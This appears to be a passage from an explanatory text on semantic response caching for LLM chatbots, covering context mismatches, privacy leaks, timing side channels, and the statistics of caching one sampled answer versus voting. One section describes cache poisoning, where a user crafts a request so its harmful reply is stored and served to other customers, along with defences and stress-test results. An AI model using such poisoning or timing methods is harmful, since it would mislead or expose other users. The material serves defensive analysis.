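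A shared cache also lets one user affect another. For example, it can show one user's private details to another, or serve an answer that somebody planted.

### The same words after different conversations

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop asks about a late order and then types "How do I cancel it?" The chatbot explains how to cancel an order, and the cache stores the reply. Another customer, who has been asking about the shop's newsletter, then types the same words. If the cache compares only the latest message, the similarity is exactly 1, so the second customer gets the reply about orders even at the strictest threshold.

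AWS's *Multi-turn conversation caching* gives the example of "Tell me more", which could follow a question about a database or one about the programming language Python. Gill and colleagues use "Change the color to red", which makes sense only if the cache also has the user's previous drawing request.

One remedy is to have a model rewrite the message before the lookup, using the conversation to turn "How do I cancel it?" into "How do I cancel my newsletter subscription?" An ordinary cache can handle that question, and customers who reached it through different conversations can share an answer. But the rewriting needs an extra model call, and its output can vary. One run might produce "cancel my newsletter" and another "unsubscribe from marketing emails". If the model misunderstands "it", the customer gets an answer to a question they didn't ask.

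Another remedy is to include the earlier messages in the comparison. AWS's sample code joins the last six messages, cuts each to 200 characters and computes one embedding for the result. This is simple, but cutting the messages can remove the detail that matters. A short follow-up is also a small part of the combined text, so "How do I cancel it?" and "How do I change it?" may have almost the same embedding after similar conversations. The six messages include the chatbot's replies, so two customers who type the same things but receive differently worded replies have different embeddings. A difference in an early reply therefore makes later cache hits less likely.

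*ContextCache* (Yan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares the message and the conversation separately. The system first looks for stored messages similar to the new one. It then combines the embeddings of the new message and the earlier ones in the conversation through self-attention, which weighs each part of a text by its relation to the others. It serves a stored answer only if the similarity between this combined embedding and the one stored with the answer also passes a threshold. In a demonstration, the cache held an answer to "What are its key features?" from a conversation about relational databases. When a user asked about cloud computing and then typed the same question, the cache correctly did not return the stored answer.

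For the main test, Yan and colleagues took 1,000 queries from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. They filled the cache with 30% of the dialogues and had GPT-4 paraphrase the queries. ContextCache's precision was 10.9% higher than GPTCache's, and its recall was 14.8% higher. The paraphrasing changed the wording of the questions but not the conversations they came from, so the test shows more about reworded questions than about identically worded questions in different conversations.

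Pan and colleagues later tested ContextCache's public code with its default settings, and 18.5% of its hits were wrong. GPTCache, which ignores the conversation, did slightly better, with 15.8% of hits wrong at a threshold of 0.80. However, the version of ContextCache they tested averages the embeddings instead of using self-attention, which Yan and colleagues had found works better. The result is a reason to be cautious about installing that code, but it doesn't show how well the published design works.

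When a question is a follow-up, MeanCache also checks whether the earlier questions in the conversation match. Gill and colleagues stored 100 standalone questions and 100 follow-ups, then sent 150 repeats and 100 new questions. MeanCache was 25% more accurate than the baseline cache.

The simplest remedy is to stop using the cache once a conversation is under way. Microsoft has a setting that skips the cache after a chosen number of messages. A shop could use it to give stored answers only to opening questions, which usually make sense on their own. Answers to follow-up questions would then vary as they did before.

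### The same words from different people

Two people can also start separate conversations with the same question and need different answers. An adult with a headache and the parent of a sick child might both ask, "What is the right dose of aspirin for a headache?" Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LaCache* that children under 16 should not take aspirin without a prescription because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. A student and a self-employed plumber might both ask, "Do I have to file a tax return?" These conversations have no history yet, so matching on history as well as the question doesn't help.

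In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on the reader. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, without giving any details about the user. Professionals from the two fields invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A language model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for each invented user.

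| Who receives the answer | Typical safety rating of the same answers |
|---|---|
| A generic user | 5 |
| A person of low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| A person of medium vulnerability | About 5 for money, 4 for health |
| A person of high vulnerability | 3 |

A score of 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The exact numbers depend on the judge and its instructions, which the researchers did not check against human ratings. But the drop for highly vulnerable people appeared with all three models and on both subjects.

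These answers came straight from the models, so a cache did not cause the problem. A cache makes it worse when the chatbot has information about the user that the cache doesn't take into account. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations from four countries in the Global South, collects details of each user's chronic conditions, family circumstances and finances from their messages before rating whether an answer is safe for that person. A model given those messages could adjust its advice, but a stored answer would not change.

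An operator can't rely on people to put the decisive detail in the question either. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to each question. They tried both the details that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention. The answers still looked safer to a judge without the user's profile than to one with it.

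Redis proposes sending the stored answer, along with the user's profile and chat history, to a cheaper model that personalises it. As with TweakLLM, each customer then gets newly written text. For the parent in the aspirin example, the cheaper model would also have to remove the stored dose entirely, which a model chosen for its price may fail to do.

The usual alternative is to divide the cache. AWS suggests one cache per user for personal assistants, one per session for short chats, one per product for online shops, and a shared one for frequently asked questions. Microsoft lets operators combine conditions so that, for example, Spanish-speaking trade customers in Germany get their own cache. Its sample code divides the cache by the caller's subscription. If all customers share one subscription, this has the same weakness as the login credential.

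### What each condition costs in reuse

Suppose 60 customers ask "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" in the same words before the stored answer expires. If the cache has k equally popular divisions and the customers fall into them at random, the average number of divisions that n customers use is

k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

The first customer in each division gets a new answer, and the others in that division get the stored one.

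| Conditions in the key | Divisions | Answers the model writes | Customers who get a stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 | 1 | 59 |
| + 2 languages | 2 | 2 | 58 |
| + 5 countries | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| + 3 loyalty levels | 30 | 26 | 34 |
| + 4 previous topics | 120 | 47 | 13 |
| A separate cache for each customer | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If the cache key includes language, country, loyalty level and previous topic, the shop has 47 separately written answers to one question, and some may contradict each other. The loss from dividing the cache this way would be smaller in practice because customers are not spread evenly. If most speak the same language and live in the same country, they share a few large divisions.

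As with the account number, a condition is worth adding only if it changes the right answer. The loyalty level matters only if some members have longer to return their shoes, and the previous topic doesn't matter for a question that makes sense on its own.

If each customer has a separate cache, one customer won't get two different answers to the same question, but two customers still might. *Semantic Caching of Contextual Summaries for Efficient Question-Answering with Language Models* (2025) makes a similar criticism of MeanCache, which stores answers on each user's device and so prevents people from sharing them.

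It is usually better to cache one answer for each group of people who share the relevant fact than one for each person. The aspirin question needs only two groups, "under 16" and "16 or over", however many people ask. But a safe dose also depends on other medicines, allergies and illnesses. Ten yes-or-no facts would make 1,024 groups, most of them empty, and the chatbot would have to find out all ten facts before it could use the cache. It may be better not to cache answers to such questions.

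### Checking the conditions of each answer

SafeCache, by Pan and colleagues, keeps the cache undivided. Fixed rules extract the conditions that a stored answer depends on from the stored question, the answer and the conversation. These conditions cover the person or item concerned, permissions, dates, the state of a booking or order, and whether the information is private. The rules also record whether the chatbot should answer, ask for confirmation or refuse. Similar rules extract the facts of the new request.

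The software looks for the fact that best matches each condition and scores the match from 0 to 1. If a stored answer has M conditions and condition i has a best score of mᵢ, then

mismatch = (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)

For example, the shop's stored answer to "How do I cancel it?" may depend on three conditions: the customer is asking about an order, the order hasn't shipped and the customer is signed in. If another customer's order has already shipped, the match scores might be 1, 0.4 and 1 (invented numbers). The average mismatch is then only 0.2, and three more matching conditions would lower it to 0.1. Because an average can hide the one condition that makes the answer wrong, separate rules check for direct contradictions, such as "not shipped" and "shipped".

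SafeCache also estimates how doubtful each match is. If two facts fit a condition almost equally well, it treats the match as uncertain. It then takes one of three routes:

| Route | When SafeCache takes it |
|---|---|
| Reuse the stored answer | The questions are similar, mismatch and doubt are low, and there is no contradiction |
| Ask a judge model | The case is borderline, or there is a contradiction but the questions are very similar |
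| Have the model write a new answer | All other cases, including borderline ones after the allowance of judge calls has run out |

SafeCache serves the stored answer only if the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, replies with the single word "VALID". Any other reply leads to a new answer.

Of the 3,225 test pairs, 1,667 had a reusable answer. In the rest, something relevant had changed, such as the state of a booking, the date or a permission. SafeCache correctly reused an answer for 36 to 41% of all pairs, or roughly 70 to 80% of the reusable ones, depending on how cautious its settings were. Between 0.18% and 0.42% of the answers it reused were wrong.

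The contradiction rules mattered most. Under the middle setting, removing them cut correct reuse from 40.2% to 31.9% and raised the share of hits that were wrong from 0.37% to 0.94%. The rules are too strict, since about a third of the cases they flagged were reusable, though the judge recovered around half of those.

The judge was also the only source of errors under the most cautious setting. Over 20 repeated test runs, it received 50 wrong answers and approved 9 of them. Every answer that SafeCache reused without the judge was right. All nine errors involved a change in the state of the conversation, the kind of change that matters for "How do I cancel it?"

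Pan and colleagues built most of the pairs by changing existing test scenarios, so live traffic may be harder. Reviewers who checked 120 pairs agreed with 119 of the labels. More importantly, the rules detect only conditions that somebody has stated. If a parent doesn't mention the child, nothing in the request contradicts the adult dose. When the rules find no conditions in the stored answer or no facts in the new request, SafeCache treats the match as unsafe, which is prudent but means that customers don't get the shared reply.

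### Private details in stored answers

A general question can lead to a private answer. Suppose a customer called Maria signs in and asks, "Can I still return my shoes?" The chatbot checks her account and replies that the trainers delivered to her office on 3 October can be returned until 2 November. Her question contains nothing private, so software that checks only questions could store this answer for everyone. The next customer who asks would see Maria's delivery details and get the wrong deadline.

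The shop therefore has to base the decision on what information the model had when it wrote the answer. If that included Maria's account, the shop should store the answer only in her own cache or not store it at all. AWS's sample code prevents this leak by restricting each search to answers stored under the same user ID. The code's database also has a field for a summary of the conversation, so the cache may hold a second copy of what customers typed. A shop that promises to delete a customer's chats has to delete that copy too.

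### What response times reveal

A stored answer usually arrives sooner than a new one. In Yan and colleagues' tests, it took about a tenth of the time. If customers share a cache, a fast reply can suggest that somebody else has recently asked the same question. That could matter a great deal in a company with 20 employees if the question was about a particular illness, though it hardly matters if the question was about worn shoes.

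The published measurements concern prompt caching, not stored answers. Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at 8 providers in 2024, and 7 of them shared a cache among all their users. Response times could therefore reveal that another user had sent a prompt with the same beginning. The researchers could not reconstruct anyone's prompts this way. After they informed the providers, at least 5 made changes. Gu and colleagues expect semantic caches to have a similar weakness but did not test any.

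*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial providers now restrict prompt caches to one organisation, workspace or account. This restriction does not protect an application's customers from each other if they all reach the model through the application's single account, because they look like one user to the provider.

Gu and colleagues suggest delaying fast replies so that they look like slow ones. Sun and Xiao show that this is not enough for prompt caches. A hit saves the server work, so the requests waiting behind it also finish earlier, and that shift can reveal the hit. They also prove, more generally, that if nobody can tell whether a text was cached, no user gains anything from what others have sent, and only the provider keeps the savings. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) attempts a compromise by isolating the beginnings of prompts according to how users share them,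 but Sun and Xiao found that its ownership records create a new leak. They recommend a separate cache for each group whose members trust one another, and they would have the application set the boundaries because it knows who its users are.

A shop that caches responses for consistency can delay stored answers with little downside, since it wants customers to get the same reply and not necessarily a fast one. The delay may still leave traces in other requests. The shop can also load its answers in advance, so that a fast reply shows only that the shop had prepared for the question.

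### Contaminated answers

A malicious user can also exploit the way a semantic cache matches questions. The user writes a request that gets a harmful reply from the model but is worded so that the cache will match it to a common question. The cache stores the reply and returns it to customers who later ask the common question. They might read false information or an advertisement, or be directed to malicious software, and they never see the request that produced the reply.

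Filters that inspect incoming requests offer uneven protection because attackers can reword a request until it passes. When Liang and colleagues tested a language model as the filter, between 1% and 87% of the contaminated answers still reached the targeted question, depending on the method of attack.

The LaCache system compares answers before it reuses one. It stores each answer with an embedding of its first 20 tokens. When a new question matches a stored one, a small, fast model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer to the new question. LaCache serves the stored answer only if the two openings are similar enough. If the fresh opening explains how to return shoes and the stored one promotes another shop, the check fails and the large model writes a full answer.

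Liang and colleagues tested two attack methods on four combinations of language model and embedding model, using 500 attempts per attack. The figures for contaminated answers include only the attempts in which the model wrote the harmful reply.

| | Without LaCache | With LaCache |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated answers that reached the targeted question | 79–95% | 0–4% |
| Harmless paraphrases that received a stored answer | 95–100% | 85–93% |

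In further tests with other methods, the worst result was a fall from 97% to 14%. The check took about 69 milliseconds per query, and the cache kept 73% to 97% of its computing savings.

The protection is weaker when the harmful part comes later in the answer. In one test, it followed a complete, ordinary answer, and 17% of all attempts succeeded. In most of those cases the customer would at least have read the genuine answer first, and the harmful part often contradicted it. LaCache's mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover false information that is close in meaning to the right answer, so a reply that says 60 days instead of 30 might pass.

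Pan and colleagues ran a similar stress test in which none of the prepared requests led to unsafe reuse with SafeCache, but all of them did with the public version of ContextCache. With GPTCache, the share of requests that led to unsafe reuse ranged from 23% at a threshold of 0.90 to 100% at 0.70.

LaCache's check could also catch ordinary false hits, such as an answer about returns served for a question about repairs. But like vCache's calls to the model, it makes replies less uniform, because a newly generated opening may not match a good stored answer. When Liang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the share of harmless paraphrases that received a stored answer fell from 93% to 88%.

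The shop can avoid most of this risk by not letting customers' conversations add anything to the shared cache. If staff load and check every stored answer, an outsider can't plant one. New questions then go to the model every time until staff add an answer.

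## Does a cache make one arbitrary draw permanent?

Unless staff load the answers themselves, a response cache stores the first answer sampled from the model. That answer is one random draw, and a second draw might have given the opposite answer. On average, storing the first draw produces no more wrong answers than having no cache, but every customer who asks a given question gets the same answer, whether it is right or wrong.

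### One draw for 10,000 customers

Suppose the shoe shop takes back worn shoes within 30 days. When a customer asks "Can I return shoes I have worn once?", the model correctly gives this policy in 60% of its draws (answer A) and wrongly says that the shop never takes back worn shoes in the other 40% (answer B). Over a month, 10,000 customers ask the question in the same words.

Without a cache, each of the 10,000 customers gets a separate draw. The number who read B averages 4,000 and will almost certainly fall between 3,800 and 4,200. With a cache that never renews its entry, every customer gets the answer drawn for the first. The average is still 4,000, but there is a 60% chance that nobody reads B and a 40% chance that everybody does.

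More generally, let N customers share m draws equally, and let p be the chance that a draw is wrong. The average number of wrong answers is Np for any m, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average, is

N × √(p(1 − p) / m)

| Arrangement | Draws | Average number who read B | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody reads B | Chance that everybody does |
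|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 10,000 | 4,000 | 49 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| One stored answer, renewed daily for 30 days | 30 | 4,000 | 894 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Five wordings stored separately | 5 | 4,000 | 2,191 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| One stored answer | 1 | 4,000 | 4,899 | 60% | 40% |

Few questions split a model's answers as evenly as 60 to 40. If the wrong answer appears in only 1% of draws, about 100 of 10,000 customers will read it without a cache, whereas with a cache there is a 1% chance that all of them will. A shop that caches 500 such questions should expect about five wrong entries, and the chance of having none is below 1%. Its overall error rate would be much the same as without a cache, but the errors would be concentrated in those few questions, and every customer who asked one of them would get the wrong answer.

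A customer who doubts an answer may also ask again. Without a cache, 60% of those who got B would get A the second time. With a cache, they get B again and may take the repetition as confirmation.

### Flips between days and between wordings

An expiry time stops one bad draw from lasting forever, but each renewal is a new draw. If the shop renews the entry every night, the chance that tomorrow's answer contradicts today's is

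0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

or 48%. In a month of 30 days the answer would change about 14 times. A wrong answer would last 1.7 days on average and a right one 2.5 days. Keeping the old text when the new answer agrees with it does not prevent these flips, because A and B disagree. Renewing the entry monthly would make them rarer, but a wrong answer would then last at least a month.

The same arithmetic applies when a cache stores two wordings of a question as separate entries, as an exact-match cache always does and a strict semantic cache often does. If the model is equally unsure about both, they contradict each other with a probability of 48%. More wordings make agreement less likely:

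| Wordings stored separately | All right | All wrong | At least two contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 3 | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% | 91% |

Wording can also change how often the model is right. If it is right in 60% of draws for one phrasing and 90% for another, there is a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) that the two cached entries disagree. Because both entries stay fixed, customers would then keep getting different rules depending on how they phrase the question.

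### Agreement with the model is not correctness

Some caches compare their stored answers with new ones from the model, but this may not protect customers from a bad first draw. In vCache, Schroeder and colleagues count the model's new answer as correct by definition. They do not check it against a gold answer, meaning one that is correct by a standard outside the model, such as the shop's written policy.

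Let e be the share of questions that the model itself gets wrong and δ the error budget. If a customer reads a wrong answer, either it differs from what the model would have written or the model would have been wrong too. The first happens to at most a share δ of customers and the second to a share e, so at most e + δ read a wrong answer. The same reasoning in reverse gives at least e − δ. vCache therefore keeps the error rate within δ of the model's own, whatever that is.

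In the shop's example, with a budget of 1%, 39% of customers read B if the cache holds A, and 41% do if it holds B. The first draw hardly matters because vCache calls the model for more than 97% of customers when the model's answers vary this much.

If the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, comparing the stored answer with new ones rarely reveals it. For example, if the model gave the wrong answer B in 99.9% of draws, vCache would soon serve B to everyone and record almost no errors.

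*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, October 2026), a study of memory for AI agents, tested its own version of vCache with five small open models on about 18,000 questions. Each question required combining two to four facts from a database, such as who directed a film and then where that person was born. The researchers replayed streams of 200,000 queries and changed some of the facts along the way. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong when checked against the gold answers. The models were wrong about as often without the cache.

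| Model | Right without memory | Right with the vCache-style cache | Right with the cache's safety margin removed | Right with tested memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.9% | 37.7% | 30.9% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 22.5% | 18.7% | 55.3% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 15.1% | 12.6% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.7% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 25.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 28.3% |

The first two columns are almost identical, as the calculation above predicts. Both cache columns use a 2% error budget. With its safety margin, the cache served 11 to 12% of queries. Removing the margin raised that to about 85% but lowered accuracy.

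Outdated facts explain few of the errors. With Qwen3-8B, about 1,240 of every 10,000 queries were cache hits, and only 30 of those hits returned an answer that had been right when stored but had since become wrong. Nearly all the other wrong hits must have returned answers that were unsuitable from the start.

A shop should not expect 62% of its stored answers to be wrong, because the models tested were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions were hard for them. Zhou and colleagues also used a smaller embedding model than the original tests of vCache did. But the finding that the cached answers were as accurate as the model that produced them still applies. If a model answers 98% of a shop's questions correctly, roughly 2% of the answers from the same cache would be wrong.

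The last column shows what outside checks can add. Each of these memories stores a chain of facts that has led to a gold answer, and the system relies on a memory only after it has proved more useful than new reasoning in a series of checked trials. Part of the gain is specific to this test, because the software looks up the stored chain exactly, while a model reasoning afresh makes mistakes. The checks also have to be reliable. When Zhou and colleagues made a random 20% of them return the wrong result, average accuracy across the five models fell from 44% to about 28%.

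### When software needs more than one draw

If the shop sends its returns question through a cache 20 times to see how often the model gets it wrong, it gets 20 copies of one answer. Twenty separate draws would contain B about eight times. A "try again" button also returns the same answer if its request goes through the cache.

*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a cache that stores a growing list of separate draws for each prompt. A developer chooses how the program reads the list. In Repeatable mode, every request starts at the top. In Independent mode, each request continues where the last one stopped, and the model generates more draws when the list runs out.

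The example prompt asks for a number between 1 and 1,000. In Repeatable mode, the first request returns 131. A second request, for two numbers, returns 131 and 561 because it starts again at the top of the list of saved answers. The program then switches to Independent mode and requests two numbers. It gets 131 and 561 again because no request in this mode has used them yet. The next request for two numbers generates two new ones, 452 and 980.

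The modes can also be nested. Suppose Alice plays two guessing games, and within each game she has to get the same number whenever the same range comes up. If her stored draws for 1 to 1,000 begin with 2 and 68, she gets 2 every time that range appears in the first game and 68 every time in the second. A chatbot could keep its answers consistent within a conversation this way, while giving each conversation its own draw. This wouldn't be enough for the shop, which also wants different customers to get the same answer.

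Dai and colleagues tried the design on SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous programming tasks. It has a model write 20 programs from a task description and scores the description partly by how much the programs agree. It then asks for a revised description and keeps it if the score improves. The scoring uses Repeatable mode so the same description always gets the same score. The revisions use Independent mode because otherwise the tool would receive the same failed revision on every attempt.

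On 100 tasks, the first run cost $1.10 in model calls and an identical second run cost nothing. Doubling the number of programs to 40 then cost $0.84, compared with $1.68 without the cache. Caching makes an experiment easy to repeat, but the repeat reuses the same draws, so it is not evidence that new draws would lead to the same result.

Older tools offer cruder controls. GPTCache's *OpenAI Chat with Temperature* describes a cache setting from 0 to 2, also called temperature, like the model's own setting. At 0, the default, GPTCache searches its store first and returns the best match. At 2, it always skips the store and calls the model. In between, a higher value makes GPTCache more likely to skip the store and makes its choice among several stored candidates more random.

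The manual demonstrates this with the question "what is github". At temperature 0, the first reply took 7.9 seconds, and the next two were identical to it and took about 0.2 seconds each. At 2, with replies limited to 30 tokens, the model produced three different replies. At 1, the first reply came from the store and the other two were new. The stored reply was one of those cut short in the run at 2, so it breaks off in the middle of the word "collaborate" even though the new request had no token limit. A request that skips the store can therefore still add to it, and a reply from one developer's experiment can later be served to another user.

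DSPy, a framework for writing programs that call language models, gives developers more precise control over caching. According to DSPy's *Language Models*, it caches calls by default, so repeating a call returns the same output, but developers can turn caching off. They can also get a new draw and store it, according to DSPy's *Cheatsheet*, by attaching a new number, called a rollout identifier, to the request and setting the temperature above 0. Two of DSPy's tools use different identifiers to collect several attempts at the same task and pick one. For the shop's test, 20 different identifiers should produce 20 separate draws.

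### Everyone wrong together, everyone corrected together

The case for sharing one answer depends on somebody checking it. Suppose a staff member reads the stored returns answer after 200 customers have received it and replaces it if it is wrong. The average number of customers who read B falls from 4,000 to 80, because there is a 40% chance that the first 200 customers received B. If the chatbot had no cache, the staff member would learn little about the other 9,999 replies by reading one.

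A cache also makes correction simpler. The shop edits one entry, and every later customer who gets that entry reads the new text. If the shop's logs record who received the old text, it can write to those customers. Without a cache, the shop would have to search thousands of differently worded replies for the wrong ones and then change the model's instructions, which might only make the error rarer. The advantage is smaller if several wordings are stored separately, because staff have to find and correct each copy.

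On the other hand, customers are less likely to alert the shop to a wrong answer if it is cached, because they all get the same one. When two customers compare answers from a chatbot without a cache, they find a contradiction 48% of the time and may ask the shop which is right.

Counting complaints about a cached answer is a poor substitute for reading it. Zhou and colleagues tested two voting rules, modelled on the agent systems ExpeL and ACE, that drop a memory once its bad results cancel out its good ones. Of 156 memories that had become unreliable, 50% and 47% were still in use under these rules at the end of the test, compared with 2% under a rule that weighted failures by how informative they were. The voting rules took about 4,000 further uses on average to drop a memory, and the weighted rule took 67.

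The weight comes from how often a memory fails when it is sound (q₀) and when it is not (q₁). One failure should cancel out

ln(q₁/q₀) / ln((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

successes. Applied to customer feedback, suppose that 5% of people who rate a right answer complain and 25% of those who rate a wrong one do. A complaint should then count for about seven expressions of thanks. If the shop counted them equally, thanks would outnumber complaints three to one even for the wrong answer, and it would probably stay.

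The spread also matters when harm isn't proportional to the number of errors. If the shop's staff can handle 5,000 disputes a month, a chatbot without a cache will almost never overwhelm them, while a single stored answer has a 40% chance of doing so. But if one wrong answer forces a public apology, the shop will almost certainly have to apologise without a cache, while a cache gives it a 60% chance of avoiding the apology.

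### Arbitrary answers and uniform answers

A decision can be arbitrary because it follows no rule, so that people in the same position get different treatment, or because it follows a rule that nobody has a good reason for. A chatbot without a cache is arbitrary in the first sense. A cache removes that problem, but if the cached answer refuses refunds, the shop now refuses everybody only because the model wrote that answer first. Public offices adopt formal procedures partly to prevent both kinds of arbitrariness, because officials have to apply a rule consistently and somebody has to justify it, whereas a cache only makes the answers consistent.

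Arbitrariness may not be the main wrong, however. Suppose an employer picks staff with a test that predicts nothing about the job. The employer hires worse people than it could, but applicants don't seem to have a right to an employer that pursues its own interests efficiently. They do have a complaint if the test discriminates against a protected group or if the employer had promised to use other criteria. The shop's customers are like applicants who were promised other criteria, because they bought shoes relying on the shop's published returns policy. Their complaint about B would be just as strong if the model wrote B every time.

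One could reply that people who lose something important deserve some reason, and that a random draw gives them none. A lottery can still be fair when several people have equal claims to something only one can have. But the shop can honour every valid return, so it doesn't need to ration the right answer, whether by separate draws or by one draw for everybody.

Uniformity causes a different problem when many organisations make the same error. An applicant who fails one employer's useless test can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses that test, the same person fails everywhere. Even a fairly accurate test might not justify shutting someone out of a whole line of work. Employers can end up rejecting the same people even if they buy different products, because systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

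Within one shop, the worn-shoes answer costs each customer at most one refund, so the comparison is weak. It is stronger if a supplier serves the same stored answers to hundreds of shops, or if the answers suit most customers but repeatedly fail the same minority. For example, if the model mentions the rules for orders from abroad in only some of its draws, a cache could store several answers that omit them, and customers abroad would lose out each time.

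Employers could use randomness to avoid all rejecting the same good candidates. If two hiring tests are equally accurate but overlook different good candidates, employers can choose between them at random for each application. This would be pointless for the returns question, which has one right answer that everyone should get. It makes more sense for questions with several good answers. If 10,000 customers ask which local cobbler to use and two are equally good, a cache could send all of them to the one the model happened to name the first time. The shop could avoid this by storing an answer that names both.

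## How can the answer to be stored be chosen better than by chance?

An operator can ask the model the same question several times and store the answer it gives most often. This keeps most occasional mistakes out of the cache. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, this method makes storing it more likely, so the operator also needs to check the chosen answer against a source outside the model and should leave some questions uncached.

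### Storing the winner of a vote

In the shoe shop's example, 60% of draws give the right answer (A) and 40% the wrong one (B), so a single stored draw has a 40% chance of being B. If the shop instead takes an odd number of draws, n, and stores the majority answer, it stores B only when more than half of the draws are B. With q as the share of draws that are wrong, the chance of this is

Σₖ C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

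where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k draws out of n. For five draws, this is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317, or 32%. The table gives the chance of storing the wrong answer for other cases.

| Share of draws that are wrong | 1 draw | 5 draws | 25 draws | 101 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% | Almost 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
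| 45% | 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

If 10,000 customers ask the question, the average number who read B falls from 4,000 with one draw to about 1,540 with 25 draws and about 200 with 101.

Close splits need many more draws. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among K independent draws returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

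1 − (a − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

where a is the number of different answers and γ is the modal answer's lead over the runner-up. For a 60/40 split, γ is 0.2 and the formula guarantees 99% certainty with about 230 draws. For 55/45, it takes about 920, because halving the lead quadruples the number. The guarantee is cautious, and about 130 draws are actually enough for the 60/40 split.

As the last row of the table shows, voting backfires when the model gives the same wrong answer in most of its draws. If 60% of the draws give the wrong answer B, a vote makes B more likely to be stored, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that B is certain to win with enough draws. More draws still help if the wrong answers are split. For example, if 40% of the draws give the right answer, 30 days, and the other 60% are divided evenly between 14 days, 60 days and "never", the right answer still comes first.

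### Where voting has helped and where it has not

Voting among several answers from the same model became widely known as self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had models reason in writing and sampled 40 answers per question. They expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. On school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. Most of the gain came from the first five to ten answers.

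The single answer in that comparison came from always taking the most likely next token, as at temperature 0. Choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the conclusion the model reaches most often. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), where models rated texts, the majority of three runs likewise matched human ratings better than a typical single run, and turning off random sampling made the ratings worse. A majority vote is therefore a better way to choose the stored answer than a single run at temperature 0.

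Voting corrects fewer answers from newer models because they make fewer inconsistent mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, asking each question five times. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of questions. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 wrong first answers and made no right ones wrong, raising its score from 97.3% to 99.0%. But GPT-5 scored 98.8% in a separate single run, so the first of the five runs may have been unlucky. For a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but made 58 right ones wrong.

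On very hard questions, voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most of the questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models for the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond set. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The averages still rose because a few large gains outweighed many losses, the worst of which was 47 percentage points.

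Taking more draws can also improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) traces this result to earlier work on mixtures of easy and hard questions. Suppose the model is right in 90% of draws for half of the shop's questions and in 45% for the other half, and its wrong draws for each question all give the same answer. On average, the shop then stores the right answer for 67.5% of questions with one draw, 70% with five, 65% with 25 and 58% with 101.

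### Agreement is weak evidence of correctness

The shop can't tell from the votes alone whether a question is easy or one that the model usually gets wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 draws per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's draws gave the same answer, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's draws agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate.

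A shop's chatbot should have a much lower error rate, because these questions are designed to be hard and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the answer options, and a chatbot's customers don't supply answer options. But in a smaller check, newer models also agreed on wrong answers. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's were wrong.

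Larger models do not necessarily make fewer of these repeated mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors in which 15 randomly drawn answers and the temperature-0 answer were all wrong in the same way. As model size increased from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, while errors that varied between draws became much rarer.

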